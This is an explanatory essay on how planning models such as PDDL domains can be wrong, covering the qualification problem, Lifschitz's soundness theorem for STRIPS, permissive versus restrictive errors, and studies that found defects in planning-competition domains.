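- Suppose it tries ball 1 and fails, for no visible reason. Either the ball or the gripper must be abnormal, and there are minimal models of both kinds. If it then turns out that the robot could have picked up ball 2 in $S_0$, the gripper was working and the fault lies with ball 1. Whether ball 1 is wet, glued or something else remains open.

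In the third case, the failure would contradict the theory if the axiom had only its original three conditions, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. With $ab$ in the axiom, the theory can stay consistent even when an obstacle that nobody listed stops the action.

The conclusion that the pick will succeed depends on the accuracy of the facts behind it, as McCarthy acknowledged. It also doesn't include a probability of success. McCarthy suggested reading a default as a probability infinitesimally close to one, which would make a long plan as safe as a short one. But if each step fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others, a seven-step plan fails about 7% of the time and a hundred-step plan about 63%. McCarthy replied to people who preferred probabilities that we don't have the numbers, and that we settle on the normal case before we have even listed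 the possibilities to which we could assign them. This seems right for possibilities like sea monsters, but it is less convincing for dropped balls in a warehouse that has a year of records on them.

### Deriving obstacles from general rules

Ginsberg and Smith objected in 1988 that the list of known obstacles is itself hard to get right. For a robot that pushes blocks around on a floor, an obvious obstacle is another block at the destination. But if a bar joins block A to block B and the robot pushes A to where B stands, B moves out of the way, so the rule needs an exception for joined blocks. If a third block stands behind B, B can't move, and the exception needs its own exception. Whoever writes the rules has to foresee each action's side effects to list what stops it. The number of obstacles also grows quickly. With 100 unconnected blocks, there are 9,900 pairs of a block and an occupied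 place it can't move to.

They proposed writing down general constraints on the world instead, such as "no two things are in the same place". The program computes the result of the action as though nothing could stop it, and rules the action out if the result violates a constraint. For example, a car with a blocked exhaust won't start, because a constraint forbids an engine from running with its exhaust blocked. They found that when nothing stops the action, this check adds essentially no time to computing the result, which the program has to do anyway.

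When an action would violate a constraint, the constraint alone doesn't determine whether the action fails or has further effects. Turning the key with a potato in the tailpipe might do nothing, or it might blow the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato in the space shuttle's exhaust nozzle would surely not keep the shuttle on the ground. Whoever writes the model therefore has to specify which constraints can block each action. In 1994 Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter drew the same distinction for the situation calculus, between constraints on states that produce further effects of an action and those that act as unwritten preconditions.

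In the gripper domain, suppose the author forgets `(free)` in the preconditions of `pick` but has recorded the constraint that the gripper holds at most one ball. A robot holding ball 1 tries to pick up ball 2, and the computed result has it holding both. If the author has marked the constraint as able to block `pick`, the program rules the action out, and the missing precondition does no harm. Otherwise, the program may compute a state in which the robot no longer holds ball 1.

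Constraints of this kind don't catch every missing precondition, however. They would miss the one in the `drop` that lacks `(robot-at ?x)`. After the impossible drop, the ball is in B, the robot is in A and the gripper is free, which is a possible state even though it couldn't have come about that way. Ginsberg and Smith concede that their constraints describe the world at a single moment and don't show what happens if somebody attempts a blocked action anyway.

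Thielscher thinks this work answers a narrower question than McCarthy's. A planner must prove that a precondition derived from constraints holds, just as it must for a written one, whereas McCarthy was concerned with conditions that we assume without proof. However, Winslett (1988), replying to Ginsberg and Smith, describes the problem much as McCarthy would have, asking when it is reasonable to assume that an action will succeed.

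### A robot with a tube of glue

Vladimir Lifschitz found in 1987 that minimising abnormality goes wrong when one action creates an obstacle to another. Thielscher illustrates this with an example about glue. In a gripper version of it, the robot has an action that glues a ball to the floor. The action requires a normal ball, a working gripper and usable glue, and it makes the ball abnormal. Nothing is known to be wrong in $S_0$. We expect that the robot can either pick up or glue ball 1 now, and that if it glues the ball, it can't pick it up in the next situation, $S_1$.

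None of these follows. At least one abnormality must exist somewhere, because if everything is normal in $S_0$ the gluing works and makes ball 1 abnormal in $S_1$. But an abnormality in $S_0$ can prevent the gluing, and then $S_1$ needs none. There are four minimal models with one abnormality each:

| The one abnormality | Pick in $S_0$ | Glue in $S_0$ | Pick in $S_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball 1, in $S_1$ | possible | possible | impossible |
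| Ball 1, in $S_0$ | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The gripper, in $S_0$ | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The glue, in $S_0$ | possible | impossible | possible |

No column has "possible" in every row, so the robot can't conclude that any particular one of these actions will work. Thielscher compares this to the gun that unloads itself in the Yale shooting problem.

Thielscher's solution is to minimise abnormalities that have no cause. Gluing the ball causes the abnormality in the first row, while nothing in the theory causes the other three. Assuming that uncaused abnormalities don't occur leaves only the first row, which is the expected one. He built this into a logic that uses Reiter's defaults and implemented it in a programming language for controlling robots.

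He also distinguishes two ways an action can fail. The robot may be unable to perform the action, as when its gripper is stuck, or it may perform the action without the usual effect, as when it lifts a block and then drops it. In a PDDL file, the first failure corresponds to a missing precondition and the second to an effect that doesn't always happen. A validator that checks the plan only against the file accepts it in both cases.

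### What an unexpected obstacle does to the verdict

Suppose a planner has produced the seven-step plan and somebody then notices that ball 1 is wet. Once this fact is added, the circumscribed axioms no longer imply that the first pick is possible, so they no longer prove that the plan works.

A PDDL validator behaves differently. If the author declares a predicate `wet` and adds `wet(ball1)` to the initial state, the validator still accepts the plan, because no precondition mentions wetness. No addition to the initial state can change the verdict in this domain, because all the preconditions and goals require facts to be true, and every state along the plan would still contain at least the facts it contained before. The verdict changes only if somebody edits the actions or the goal, or removes a fact from the initial state. The file has no place to record that the robot tried step 1 and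 failed.

This rigidity has an advantage, because a plan that is valid for a given file stays valid for that file, no matter who checks it. A default conclusion depends on what the reasoner knew when drawing it, so a second checker with one more fact may correctly reach the opposite verdict. Default conclusions can also be harder to check, because circumscription in general produces a second-order formula, although McCarthy pointed out that it reduces to a first-order one in many everyday domains. And a robot withdraws a default only after it learns about the ball.

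PDDL does have one default, the closed-world assumption. An author can use it to imitate $ab$ by requiring `(not (abnormal ?b))` in `pick` and deriving `abnormal` from either `wet` or `glued`. With that change, adding `wet(ball1)` to the initial state makes the validator reject the plan.

### What one more precondition costs

An author who adds wetness to `pick` can write the precondition as `(not (wet ?b))` or `(dry ?b)`. Under the closed-world assumption, this choice determines which error can occur when nobody has checked a ball. With `(not (wet ?b))`, an unchecked wet ball satisfies the precondition. With `(dry ?b)`, an unchecked ball counts as unfit, so the planner may report that no plan exists even though every ball is dry.

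With 100 balls, the precondition `(dry ?b)` also requires 100 readings and 100 more initial facts, and twenty such conditions would require 2,000 of each. If one ball in a thousand is wet and a reading takes five seconds, the robot spends about 83 minutes on readings for each wet ball it finds. That is a waste if a slip only loses half a minute, but worthwhile if the "balls" are flasks of acid. Thielscher argues that the absence of a potato in the tailpipe should not be an ordinary precondition of starting a car, since the driver would have to check every time, and somebody could still block the tailpipe while the driver walks round to the front door. Likewise, a ball that was dry at the start may be wet by step 5, but the model will still treat it as dry by inertia.

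A precondition can also exclude plans that would have worked. The gripper may be able to hold a slightly damp ball, and a powerful engine may clear a blocked exhaust. If `pick` rules out every condition that has ever caused a slip, few spurious plans will remain, but the planner may find no plan for a room full of balls that the robot could have carried.

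## When does a plan that works in the model also work in the world?

A plan can succeed even when its model has gaps. The gripper domain has no predicate for wetness, but its seven-step plan works whenever the balls are dry. In *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987), Vladimir Lifschitz worked out which parts of a STRIPS description have to be right for its plans to work.

### Sound descriptions

Lifschitz distinguished the program's database from the world. The program has an initial set of formulas and, for each operator (the STRIPS word for an action in the model), a precondition, a delete list and an add list. The world has states, and each operator stands for a real action $f$ that leads from one state to another. $f$ has no value in states where nobody can perform the action.

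An atom is an elementary statement such as `at(ball1, A)`, with no "and", "or" or "not" in it. An operator's description is sound relative to the real action $f$ if three things are true for every state $s$ that satisfies the precondition:

1. It is possible to perform the action in $s$, so $f(s)$ exists.
2. Every atom that is true in $s$ and not on the delete list is still true in $f(s)$.
3. Everything on the add list is true in $f(s)$.

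A system is sound if all its operators have sound descriptions and its initial formulas are true in the real initial state. Lifschitz proved that if the system is sound and the program accepts a plan, then the real actions can be performed one after another from the initial state, and every formula in the program's final database is true in the resulting state.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps, the database is the initial one, which is true by assumption. Suppose that everything in the database is true after $i-1$ steps. The program accepted step $i$, so that step's precondition follows from the database and must be true. By clause 1, the action can go ahead. Any atom in the new database either came from the add list, and is true by clause 3, or was already there and was not on the delete list, and is true by clause 2. So everything in the database is still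 true after $i$ steps.

Because of the inertia assumption, clause 2 requires the author to include in the delete list every atom that the action can make false. The faulty `drop` that never ends the holding fails this clause, and the `drop` without `(robot-at ?x)` fails clause 1.

Abdulaziz and Lammich proved the theorem in Isabelle to check their semantics for PDDL. The proof is in the theory *Lifschitz_Consistency* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of machine-checked mathematics. PDDL allows negative preconditions, so they needed two more clauses: a false atom stays false if the action doesn't add it, and a deleted atom becomes false unless the action also adds it.

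They then proved that every well-formed PDDL action has a sound description. They construct the $f$ in that proof from the file itself, so in any state that satisfies the file's precondition, it makes exactly the changes in the file's effects. For the `drop` without `(robot-at ?x)`, this $f$ puts a ball in room B while the robot is in room A, and the description is sound relative to it. The proof is a useful test of the semantics, but it doesn't show that the description is sound for any real gripper.

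### Formulas that no action deletes

Adding a true premise could do harm in STRIPS, unlike in ordinary logic. McCarthy's note *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985) reports an informal memo in which Lifschitz pointed out that a working STRIPS system may be "unstable" when someone adds a true proposition to its database. Unless the system deletes the proposition when it stops being true, later actions can lead to a contradiction.

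For example, suppose the database in the gripper domain also contains two compound formulas, "some ball is in room A" and "no ball is in two rooms". Both are true at the start. No delete list contains either, so both stay in the database throughout the seven-step plan.

- After step 5, ball 1 is in room B and the robot holds ball 2. The program can infer that ball 1 is not in room A, so some other ball must be, so ball 2 is on the floor of room A.
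- After step 7, both balls are in room B, and the database contradicts itself, so a program that checks preconditions and goals by theorem proving, as STRIPS did, would now accept any of them.

Applying clause 2 to every formula, not only to atoms, would rule out this database and nearly every useful operator. Picking up the last ball in room A makes "some ball is in room A" false, along with "some ball is in room A or Q" for every Q that is false afterwards, and the delete list would have to contain all of these formulas. Lifschitz instead applies the clause only to atoms, and allows a compound formula in the initial database or on an add list only if it is true in every state. "No ball is in two rooms" is true in every state, but "some ball is in room A" isn't.

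PDDL avoids this problem by not allowing "or" in initial states or effects, and Abdulaziz and Lammich left out compound effects because they considered them practically irrelevant. A milder form remains when a model's author uses an atom for a fact that depends on other facts. *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* mentions that Nils Nilsson wanted to keep facts such as "nothing is on top of block $x$" in the database, to avoid recomputing them after every move. The gripper's `free` is such a fact, because it is true exactly when the robot holds no ball. If the author forgets to make `pick` delete it, the model lets the robot pick up every ball in the room without putting any down.

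### From world states to model states

Lifschitz assumed only that each formula is either true or false in a state of the world, without saying what a state is. Abdulaziz and Lammich defined a state as an assignment of true or false to every atom, which suits a proof assistant but leaves out anything the atoms don't describe. If none of the nine atoms describes whether the ball is wet, a room with a wet ball and the same room with a dry one are the same state, so no function of that state can make the ball slip in one room and the pick succeed in the other.

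We can keep the wetness by letting a world state $w$ include everything about the world, and writing $m(w)$ for the set of the model's facts that are true in $w$. The mapping $m$ is the link between the world and the file. Let $f_a$ be the real action behind the model action $a$, and let $w_0$ be the real starting state. The requirements are then:

- **Start:** $m(w_0) = s_I$.
- **Executability:** if $a$ is applicable in $m(w)$, then it is possible to perform $f_a$ in $w$.
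- **Matching:** $m(f_a(w)) = (m(w) \setminus eff^-) \cup eff^+$.

The matching condition means that we get the same set of facts whether we let the robot act and then describe the result, or describe the situation first and compute the result from the file. If a real action can have several outcomes, the condition has to hold for each of them. The proof is again by induction. If $m(w_{i-1}) = s_{i-1}$ and the validator has found $a_i$ applicable in $s_{i-1}$, the robot can perform the action, and $m(w_i) = s_i$. Therefore $m(w_n)$ contains the goal facts, so they are true in the world.

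Many world states map to the same model state. For example, $m$ gives `at(ball1, A)` both for a ball in the middle of room A and for one wedged in a corner, where the real pick fails. Without a new fact to distinguish the two cases, the model's author has to allow the pick in both, which is a permissive error, or forbid it in both, which is a restrictive error. This problem arises for almost every action in robot models that leave out geometry.

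### What a single plan needs

The induction uses the executability and matching conditions only for the actions in the plan, and only in the states where the robot performs them. Model errors elsewhere therefore do not affect the result.

In the two-ball domain, the robot can take 32 different steps between its 16 reachable states: 16 moves, 8 picks and 8 drops. The seven-step plan uses 7 of them. Leaving `(robot-at ?x)` out of `drop` adds 8 false steps, which the robot can't actually take, in which a ball lands in the room where the robot isn't. This makes the domain unsound by Lifschitz's definition, but the seven-step plan is still valid in it and still works in the world because it uses none of the false steps. The spurious four-step plan fails in the world because it uses two of them.

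For the seven-step plan, the matching condition covers nine facts after each step, or 63 values in total. Only 18 of these are changes. The other 45 must stay as they were, and the file doesn't mention them.

When all preconditions and goals are positive, as they are here, even fewer values matter. It is then enough that every fact in the model state is true in the world, $s_i \subseteq m(w_i)$, and other facts may be true as well. To see this, weaken the matching condition to

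$(m(w) \setminus eff^-) \cup eff^+ \subseteq m(f_a(w))$

and suppose that $s \subseteq m(w)$. If $pre^+ \subseteq s$, then $pre^+ \subseteq m(w)$, so the real action is possible. Removing and adding the same facts on both sides preserves the inclusion, so

$(s \setminus eff^-) \cup eff^+ \subseteq (m(w) \setminus eff^-) \cup eff^+ \subseteq m(f_a(w))$.

The new model state is again a subset of what is true, so the induction continues. This is Lifschitz's original one-sided version, which has no clauses about false atoms.

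Working backwards from the goal shows which facts the plan uses. After step 7, only the positions of the two balls matter. Before step 7, the robot must be holding ball 2 in room B, with ball 1 already there, and so on back to the start. Over the seven steps, 22 of the 63 values matter. If a lamp is on but the file omits that fact and so treats it as off, the plan is unaffected. A robot can also check the facts that matter as it carries out the plan. But if an action has a negative precondition, such as a door that must not be locked, a true fact missing from the file can make the plan fail.

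The weakened condition also shows the direction in which each kind of mistake in an action errs, as long as all preconditions and goals are positive:

| Part of the action | Something missing | Something superfluous |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | permissive | restrictive |
| Add effects | restrictive | permissive |
| Delete effects | permissive | restrictive |

For example, if `drop` fails to add `(free)`, the robot can never pick up a second ball in the model, but every plan the model accepts will work. Negative preconditions can reverse the two rows about effects.

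### When the model has no plan

A claim that no plan exists requires the opposite guarantee, that everything that could happen in the world has a counterpart in the model.

Suppose that $m(w_0) = s_I$, and that whenever the robot could change the world from $w$ to $w'$, either $m(w') = m(w)$ or some action applicable in $m(w)$ leads to $m(w')$. Suppose also that $m(w)$ contains the goal facts for every world state $w$ that would satisfy the person who set the goal. If the robot could reach such a state through $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_k$, each change along the way would either leave the model state unchanged or correspond to a model action, and those actions, in order, would form a valid plan. So if the model has no plan, the robot cannot reach the goal in the world.

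A plan certificate depends only on the few steps the robot will actually take, while an unsolvability certificate depends on every step it could take, including those for which the file has no action. For example, the missionaries and cannibals puzzle has no solution with four of each and a two-seat boat. A proof of this in Amarel's notation would be correct, but if the real river had a bridge, all eight could walk across it together.

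Some unsolvability certificates narrow down what has to be true. Reservoir, the package index of the proof language Lean, lists *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, a checker for certificates that Salomé Eriksson introduced in her 2019 thesis. One of her forms of certificate is a set of states that contains the initial state but no goal state, and that no applicable action leads out of. For the over-cautious `move`, which requires a free gripper, four states make up such a set: two with both balls on the floor of room A and the robot in A or B, and two with the robot in room A holding one of the balls. In reality, the robot can leave this set by driving to room B while holding either ball.

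We can test a certificate that no action leads out of a set of states by looking for one real action that does. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the search has to cover possibilities such as throwing the ball, nudging it through the door and asking somebody for help.

A planner's unsupported report that it found no plan is even weaker evidence, since the planner may have made an error. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz used a verified translation of planning problems into propositional logic as a reference and found that a state-of-the-art planner had wrongly reported that some problems had no solution of a certain length.

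Permissive errors therefore endanger plans, and restrictive errors endanger claims that no plan exists:

| | Only permissive errors | Only restrictive errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan certificate** | Unsafe: the plan may include a step that is impossible in reality. | Safe: every step in the plan is real, though the planner may miss other plans. |
| **Unsolvability certificate** | Safe: the model allows everything the world does, and still has no plan. | Unsafe: the real solution may use a step that the model forbids. |

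A plan made with the `drop` that lacks `(robot-at ?x)` may fail on the real robot. But if the goal is to hold both balls at once, the planner will report that there is no plan, and the real robot can't do it either. With the overly restrictive `move`, the planner wrongly reports that the two-ball problem has no plan, but any plan it finds, such as one for driving an empty robot to room B, will work.

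Most wrong effects are both permissive and restrictive. For example, if the model's `carry` action moves a bag but not the ball inside it, the model includes a result that can't happen and omits the one that does. This error can invalidate both kinds of certificate.

An author who can't make a model exact can still write two models that err in known directions, a cautious one with only restrictive errors and a generous one with only permissive errors. Any plan in the cautious model works in the world, and if the generous model has no plan, no working plan exists. Some methods for repairing models start from optimistic versions for a similar reason. The two ways of writing the dryness precondition give such a pair. If nobody has checked ball 1, only the `(not (wet ?b))` version has a plan, so the two models don't settle whether a working plan exists. Checking ball 1 once may be enough to settle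 it.

### How error adds up over a long plan

Every step brings its own executability and matching conditions, so a long plan has more ways to fail. If each step again fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others, a 50-step plan succeeds with probability

$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$,

or about 60% of the time. At this rate the odds fall below even after 69 steps. For a 95% chance of finishing 50 steps, the model may go wrong at only about one step in a thousand.

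The independence assumption does a lot of work here. Without it, a failure rate of 1% at each of 50 steps is compatible with any success rate from 50% to 99%. Consider a robot that has to pick up 50 balls, counting only the picks, in three warehouses where any given pick fails one time in a hundred:

| Why picks fail | One pick works | All 50 picks work |
|---|---|---|
| On one day in a hundred the gripper's motor is burnt out | 99% | 99% |
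| Each ball has its own 1% chance of being stuck to the floor | 99% | 60.5% |
| Exactly one of the 100 balls in the room is stuck, and the robot needs 50 of them | 99% | 50% |

A log of past picks that recorded only the overall failure rate would look the same in all three warehouses. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is always valid if each one is the chance that a step goes as modelled given that all earlier steps did. In the warehouse with the bad motor, that chance is 0.99 for the first pick and 1 for the other 49, so one trial pick in the morning shows whether that day's picks will succeed. In the other two warehouses, a trial pick reveals almost nothing about the next ball.

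The steps of a real plan are likely to share causes of failure, because real plans repeat a few actions many times. A 50-step gripper plan may use the same `pick` rule a dozen times, and a precondition missing from the rule is missing each time. The 60% estimate is therefore too pessimistic for some plans, and failures cluster.

The 60% figure is too high for two other reasons. Facts go out of date during a long plan, so the last pick is less likely to work than the first. The planner also doesn't choose steps at random. In the faulty domain, 32 of the 40 possible steps are real, so a step drawn at random is sound 80% of the time, but the shortest plan for the two balls always fails.

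A natural response is to plan less far ahead and observe the world more often. Researchers were debating this in 1988, when Swartout collected their summaries in *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning*. Thomas Dean thought that working out a whole plan in advance is "perhaps" warranted when the planner knows the current situation completely and has an accurate model of its actions. According to the report, the exact effects of an intervention in medicine or military operations are unpredictable, and recovery along the way may not be feasible. When it isn't, the planner has to commit to the long plan despite its accumulated chance of failure.

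## What mistakes have been found in planning domains?

The gripper domain errors discussed so far were introduced deliberately. People looking for genuine errors mostly search the International Planning Competition domains, because these files are public and researchers keep using them for years.

### Errors that a tool could spot

*Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes* (Sleath and Bercher, 2023) lists errors that a parser or an editor could in principle detect. Syntactic errors break the rules of the language. Semantic errors leave the file legal but suggest that its author meant something else, so a tool should only warn the author about them. The classes below follow a reader's summary of the paper (November 2023), and the examples apply them to the gripper domain.

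| Kind | Class | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Inconsistent parameters | `(robot-at ?b ?x)` | The predicate takes only a room. |
| Syntactic | Undefined entity | `(gripper-empty)` | The domain declares `free` instead. |
| Syntactic | General syntax error | `(robot-at x)` | Without its question mark, `x` is a constant. |
| Syntactic | Duplicate definition | `(:predicates (free) (free))` | The same predicate appears twice. |
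| Syntactic | Cyclic types | `(:types ball - toy toy - ball)` | Each type is a subtype of the other. |
| Syntactic | Undeclared parameter | `:parameters (?b - ball)` in `drop` | The action also uses `?x`. |
| Semantic | Complementary effects | `:effect (and (free) (not (free)))` | The action adds and deletes the same fact. |
| Semantic | Unsatisfiable precondition | `:precondition (and (free) (holding ?b))` | No reachable state contains both facts. |
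| Semantic | Unused element | `:parameters (?x ?y - room ?b - ball)` in `move` | Nothing in the action mentions `?b`. |
| Semantic | Redundant effect | `(robot-at ?x)` as an effect of `pick` | It was already a precondition. |
| Semantic | Immutable predicate | `(dry ?b)` as a precondition of `pick` | No action ever changes it. |

Many semantic warnings are harmless. A predicate that records which rooms adjoin each other is flagged as immutable, but no action should change it. Even the original gripper domain has complementary effects, because it lets the robot "move" from room A to room A, which deletes and adds robot-at(A) in one step. The addition is applied after the deletion, so the state doesn't change.

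In the version of the 2002 competition's Rovers domain without durations, the actions for sending data delete the facts that the rover is available and that the lander's channel is free, then add both back in the same effect. This is probably left over from the version with durations, where the rover is busy while it transmits. It is harmless under PDDL's rule that deletions apply before additions, but a planner that applied deletions last would treat the channel as permanently blocked after the first message.

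Other warnings take a lot of computation. To prove that a precondition can never hold, a program has to work out which states the actions can reach, which is as hard as planning. The distinction between syntactic and semantic errors also isn't sharp. Sleath and Bercher record in the notes to their public dataset, *Experimental Results for the PRICAI 2023 Paper* (2023), that they moved some test cases from the syntactic group to the semantic one before the final version.

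They wrote flawed domains containing these errors, 56 by the summary's count, and ran them through well-known planners and editors. The systems they cite include the planners Fast Downward, PANDA, HyperTensioN and Lilotane, the website planning.domains, and a PDDL plug-in for VS Code. According to the summary, no tool detected every error, and no tool was strictly stronger than another. An author who changes tools may therefore just miss different errors. The dataset includes the tools' version numbers, because later versions may catch more.

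A parser can miss small typos in a file. Linköping University warns students on its planning course that VAL's parser doesn't notice a missing space between a dash and a type, as in `crate7 -crate`.

*HDDL Parser* (Yousefi and Bercher, 2025) presents a newer checker for hierarchical planning, in which the planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. The checker found critical errors in one of the 33 domains from the hierarchical track of the 2023 competition. It also found previously unknown critical errors in Sleath and Bercher's benchmark, a collection of deliberate mistakes.

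### What the list would miss

We have seen four faulty versions of the gripper domain so far. For each, we can work out whether a tool that detected all eleven classes perfectly would print anything.

| Fault | Direction | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| `drop` doesn't require the robot to be in the room | permissive | none |
| `drop` never ends the holding | permissive | none |
| `pick` never deletes `free` | permissive | redundant effect: `drop` adds `free`, which is always true already |
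| `move` requires a free gripper | restrictive | unsatisfiable preconditions: no ball ever reaches room B, so four of the ten concrete actions can never apply |

The tool gives the two warnings only if it also reads the initial state. Both point to an action other than the one the author got wrong, but someone who followed them up would soon find the real fault.

The first fault triggers no warnings because the file declares every name and uses every parameter, and every effect can change the state. Spotting it requires knowing that a robot can't put a ball down in a room where it isn't. Domains written by language models can also be well-formed but wrong. In *ALPSBench* (2026), a test on 24 new domains, the models' files were mostly well-formed and gave executable plans, but those plans rarely passed when checked against the correct domain.

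### Which starting states belong to a domain

A PDDL domain file can describe every action correctly and still allow impossible problems. *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains* (Grundke, Röger and Helmert, 2024) gives the example of Blocksworld, in which a robot hand stacks blocks on a table. A tower can't be circular, but the domain file doesn't prevent a problem file from starting with block A on block B and block B on block A. Planning researchers state such rules in prose or assume them.

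Grundke and colleagues proposed writing the conventions into the domain as legality axioms. These are rules for derived predicates, like the rule for `located` in the example of the bag, and they compute from the initial state whether the problem is legal. Two of the rules for Blocksworld exclude circular towers:

$above(x, y) \leftarrow on(x, y) \vee \exists z\,(on(x, z) \wedge above(z, y))$

$illegal() \leftarrow \exists x\; above(x, x)$

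The first rule defines a block as "above" everything beneath it in its tower, and the second makes the state illegal if any block is above itself. Other rules require, for example, that no block rests on two others and that the hand starts empty. The last rule makes the state legal if nothing has made it illegal.

The gripper domain would need rules that put the robot and each ball in exactly one room and leave the gripper free and empty. Its nine facts allow 512 states, and 8 of them satisfy these rules, because the robot and each of the two balls can be in either of two rooms.

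Goals can be absurd as well. Grundke and colleagues therefore give the whole domain a single goal, and copy whatever a particular problem asks for into its initial state under new names. In Blocksworld the facts $on_g(x, y)$ list the requested positions, and the shared goal is

$\forall x, y\,(on_g(x, y) \rightarrow on(x, y))$.

Because the requests are now part of the initial state, the axioms can also require that they describe a single tower.

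If the axioms may use an arbitrary ordering of the objects, they can express every property that a program can check in polynomial time. Grundke and colleagues wrote axioms that recognise whether a map is a rectangular grid. For Transport, a delivery domain, they wrote axioms that admit only solvable problems, by requiring that some truck with room to carry a package can reach both the package and its destination.

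However, legality axioms constrain only the start and the goal, so they would accept the same eight starting states for every faulty version of the gripper domain in the table above.

### Checking the competition's problems

Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026), in *Verifinsta*, implemented the idea. Verifinsta first checks that a problem's goal fits the shared form. It then creates a planning problem with the same initial state, no actions, and "the state is legal" as the goal. The only possible plan is the empty one, and it works exactly when the initial state is legal. Any complete planner that handles derived predicates can therefore determine whether the initial state is legal, and so can VAL.

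They tested 1,688 problems from nine of the ten domains in the learning track of the 2023 competition. The axioms came from their work the previous year, in which they tried to capture the properties that the competition's problem generators guarantee. They obtained the following results after making some corrections to the axioms.

| Domain | Problems | Legal | Illegal | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
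| Childsnack | 188 | 149 | 7 | 32 |
| Floortile | 187 | 169 | 1 | 17 |
| Rovers | 189 | 155 | 5 | 29 |
| Spanner | 179 | 142 | 0 | 37 |
| Five others | 945 | 945 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,688 | 1,560 | 13 | 115 |

The planner reached its limit of five minutes or four gigabytes of memory on the 115 undecided problems. Raising the time limit to thirty minutes settled only eight more. Of the 1,573 problems with a verdict, 13 (less than 1%) were illegal. All 13 were very small "base cases" that seem to have been written at least partly by hand. The undecided problems are among the largest in their domains, so a generator probably produced them, and they are probably legal.

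In the Floortile domain, robots paint the tiles of a floor. The initial state of its one illegal problem lists a tile as clear although a robot is standing on it. If the problem has a second robot, a valid plan could move that robot onto the occupied tile. This is a permissive error, and a review of the actions would not find it because it is in the initial state.

In Rovers, the generator ensures that at least one rover has the equipment for each image and each soil or rock analysis the problem requires. Four of the five illegal problems break this rule. If no rover can do a required analysis, the problem would ordinarily have no plan, and a planner that searched until it ran out of time would look worse than it is.

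The axioms themselves can be wrong, as they were for Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. In the first run, Verifinsta rejected 127 of the 188 Childsnack problems, mainly because the axioms required as many portions of bread and of filling as there are sandwiches, while the competition's generator provides as many as there are children. Grundke and colleagues changed the axioms to match the generator, which left seven illegal problems. Three have more gluten-free portions than allergic children. The other four have more portions than children and would have been legal under the old axioms.

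Verifinsta can show that a problem and a set of axioms conflict, but someone still has to decide which to change. For childsnack, neither version of the axioms accepts all the problems.

The first experiments also found small mistakes in the axioms of some domains, such as variables that don't exist. The Floortile axioms printed in 2024 contain a similar mistake. One rule should forbid two tiles from sharing both a row and a column, but it uses the row variable in both places and never uses the column variable. As written, the rule applies only to the top left corner of the grid, though other rules may cover some of the same cases. A check for Sleath and Bercher's class of unused elements would have found this mistake.

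### Why defects survive in competitions

*What you always wanted to know about the deterministic part*, by Vallati, Chrpa and McCluskey, reports on the 2014 competition, which used 23 domain models. Fourteen of them came from earlier competitions, partly so that the organisers could measure progress over the years, and any defects in those files carried over. The organisers kept the choice of domains and problems secret until they announced the results, so the competitors couldn't review the new models beforehand.

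VAL checked the plans against the same domain file that the planners used, so it couldn't detect a precondition missing from that file. When a planner solved few or no problems in several domains, the organisers looked for the cause in the planner's logs, and they gave three teams a week to fix bugs. This approach is sensible for a contest between planners, since no real car or robot has to carry out the plans.

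Some omissions in competition domains are deliberate. For the 2004 competition, the organisers adapted five applications: airport ground traffic, oil product pipelines, checking safety properties in software, restoring power after a fault, and setting up calls on a mobile phone network. They described the simplifications as inevitable and often drastic. They avoided some by translating complicated features into simpler versions of the planning language, whereas earlier organisers had dropped the interesting constraints.

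One version of the pipeline domain limits the capacity of the storage tanks, and another ignores it. A valid plan for the second may pump more oil into an area than its tanks can hold. In the power domain, the planner knows where the faults are, while the operators of a real network often have to infer this from unreliable sensors.

The organisers left out the tanks deliberately, to make test problems of a suitable difficulty. But the effect on a plan certificate is the same as if they had forgotten them, and the domain file doesn't record whether the omission was deliberate. Somebody who downloads the version without tanks as a starting point for a real pipeline has a permissive model.

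### Models that are correct but badly written

An accurate model can still be nearly useless for planning. Vallati and Chrpa (2019), in *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines*, observe that most planners were designed with simple, well-made models by planning experts in mind. Planners simplify a model before they search, for instance by recognising symmetries, but Vallati and Chrpa point out that these techniques address only a few of the ways a model can be poorly engineered.

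For example, suppose `move` in the gripper domain has an unused parameter, `?b - ball`. Every plan still works, and the model is as accurate as before. With 100 balls, though, the two moves between rooms become 200, because each is repeated for every ball. A second unused ball parameter increases the moves to 20,000 and the total number of concrete actions from the original 402 to 20,400. In every state with the robot in room A, a planner that doesn't remove the duplicates then generates 10,000 copies of the same next state.

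The order of the lines in a model can also affect planning speed. In *LLMs for AI Planning*, Patil (2024) describes a 2015 study in which Vallati and other researchers rearranged the predicates, actions and conditions in existing models without changing their meaning. Some planners then found plans up to 300 times faster on certain problems.

An inefficiently written model doesn't weaken the certificate of any plan that the planner finds. But if the planner runs out of time, the user doesn't know whether a plan exists. The user may also be tempted to speed up the planner by deleting awkward conditions, which would make an accurate model too permissive.

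### Outside the competitions

Remote Agent was a NASA program that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space One during an experiment in May 1999. Its planner ran on board, and nobody reviewed its plans before the spacecraft began to carry them out. The experiment is well known for a software fault that appeared in flight, when two processes in the executive, the part that carried out the plans, ended up waiting for each other. The planning model did not cause this fault.

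Benjamin Smith, Martin Feather and Nicola Muscettola described in 2000 how they had tested the planner before the flight. The planner and its model had billions of possible inputs and outputs, and the testers had no established way to measure how many a set of tests covered. They also had to decide what makes a plan correct. Agreement with the model wasn't enough, because they were testing the model too. The model, the interfaces and the requirements also kept changing during the tests.

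It is hard to estimate an error rate from these findings. The competition figures, one hierarchical domain in 33 and 13 starting states in 1,573, come from files that specialists wrote or reviewed. They also count only errors that a program could detect without knowledge of the world, so neither would include a missing precondition like the one in `drop`. Companies rarely publish the models they use, and when a plan fails in a warehouse, the staff may never find out whether the cause was the model, a sensor or a worn motor.

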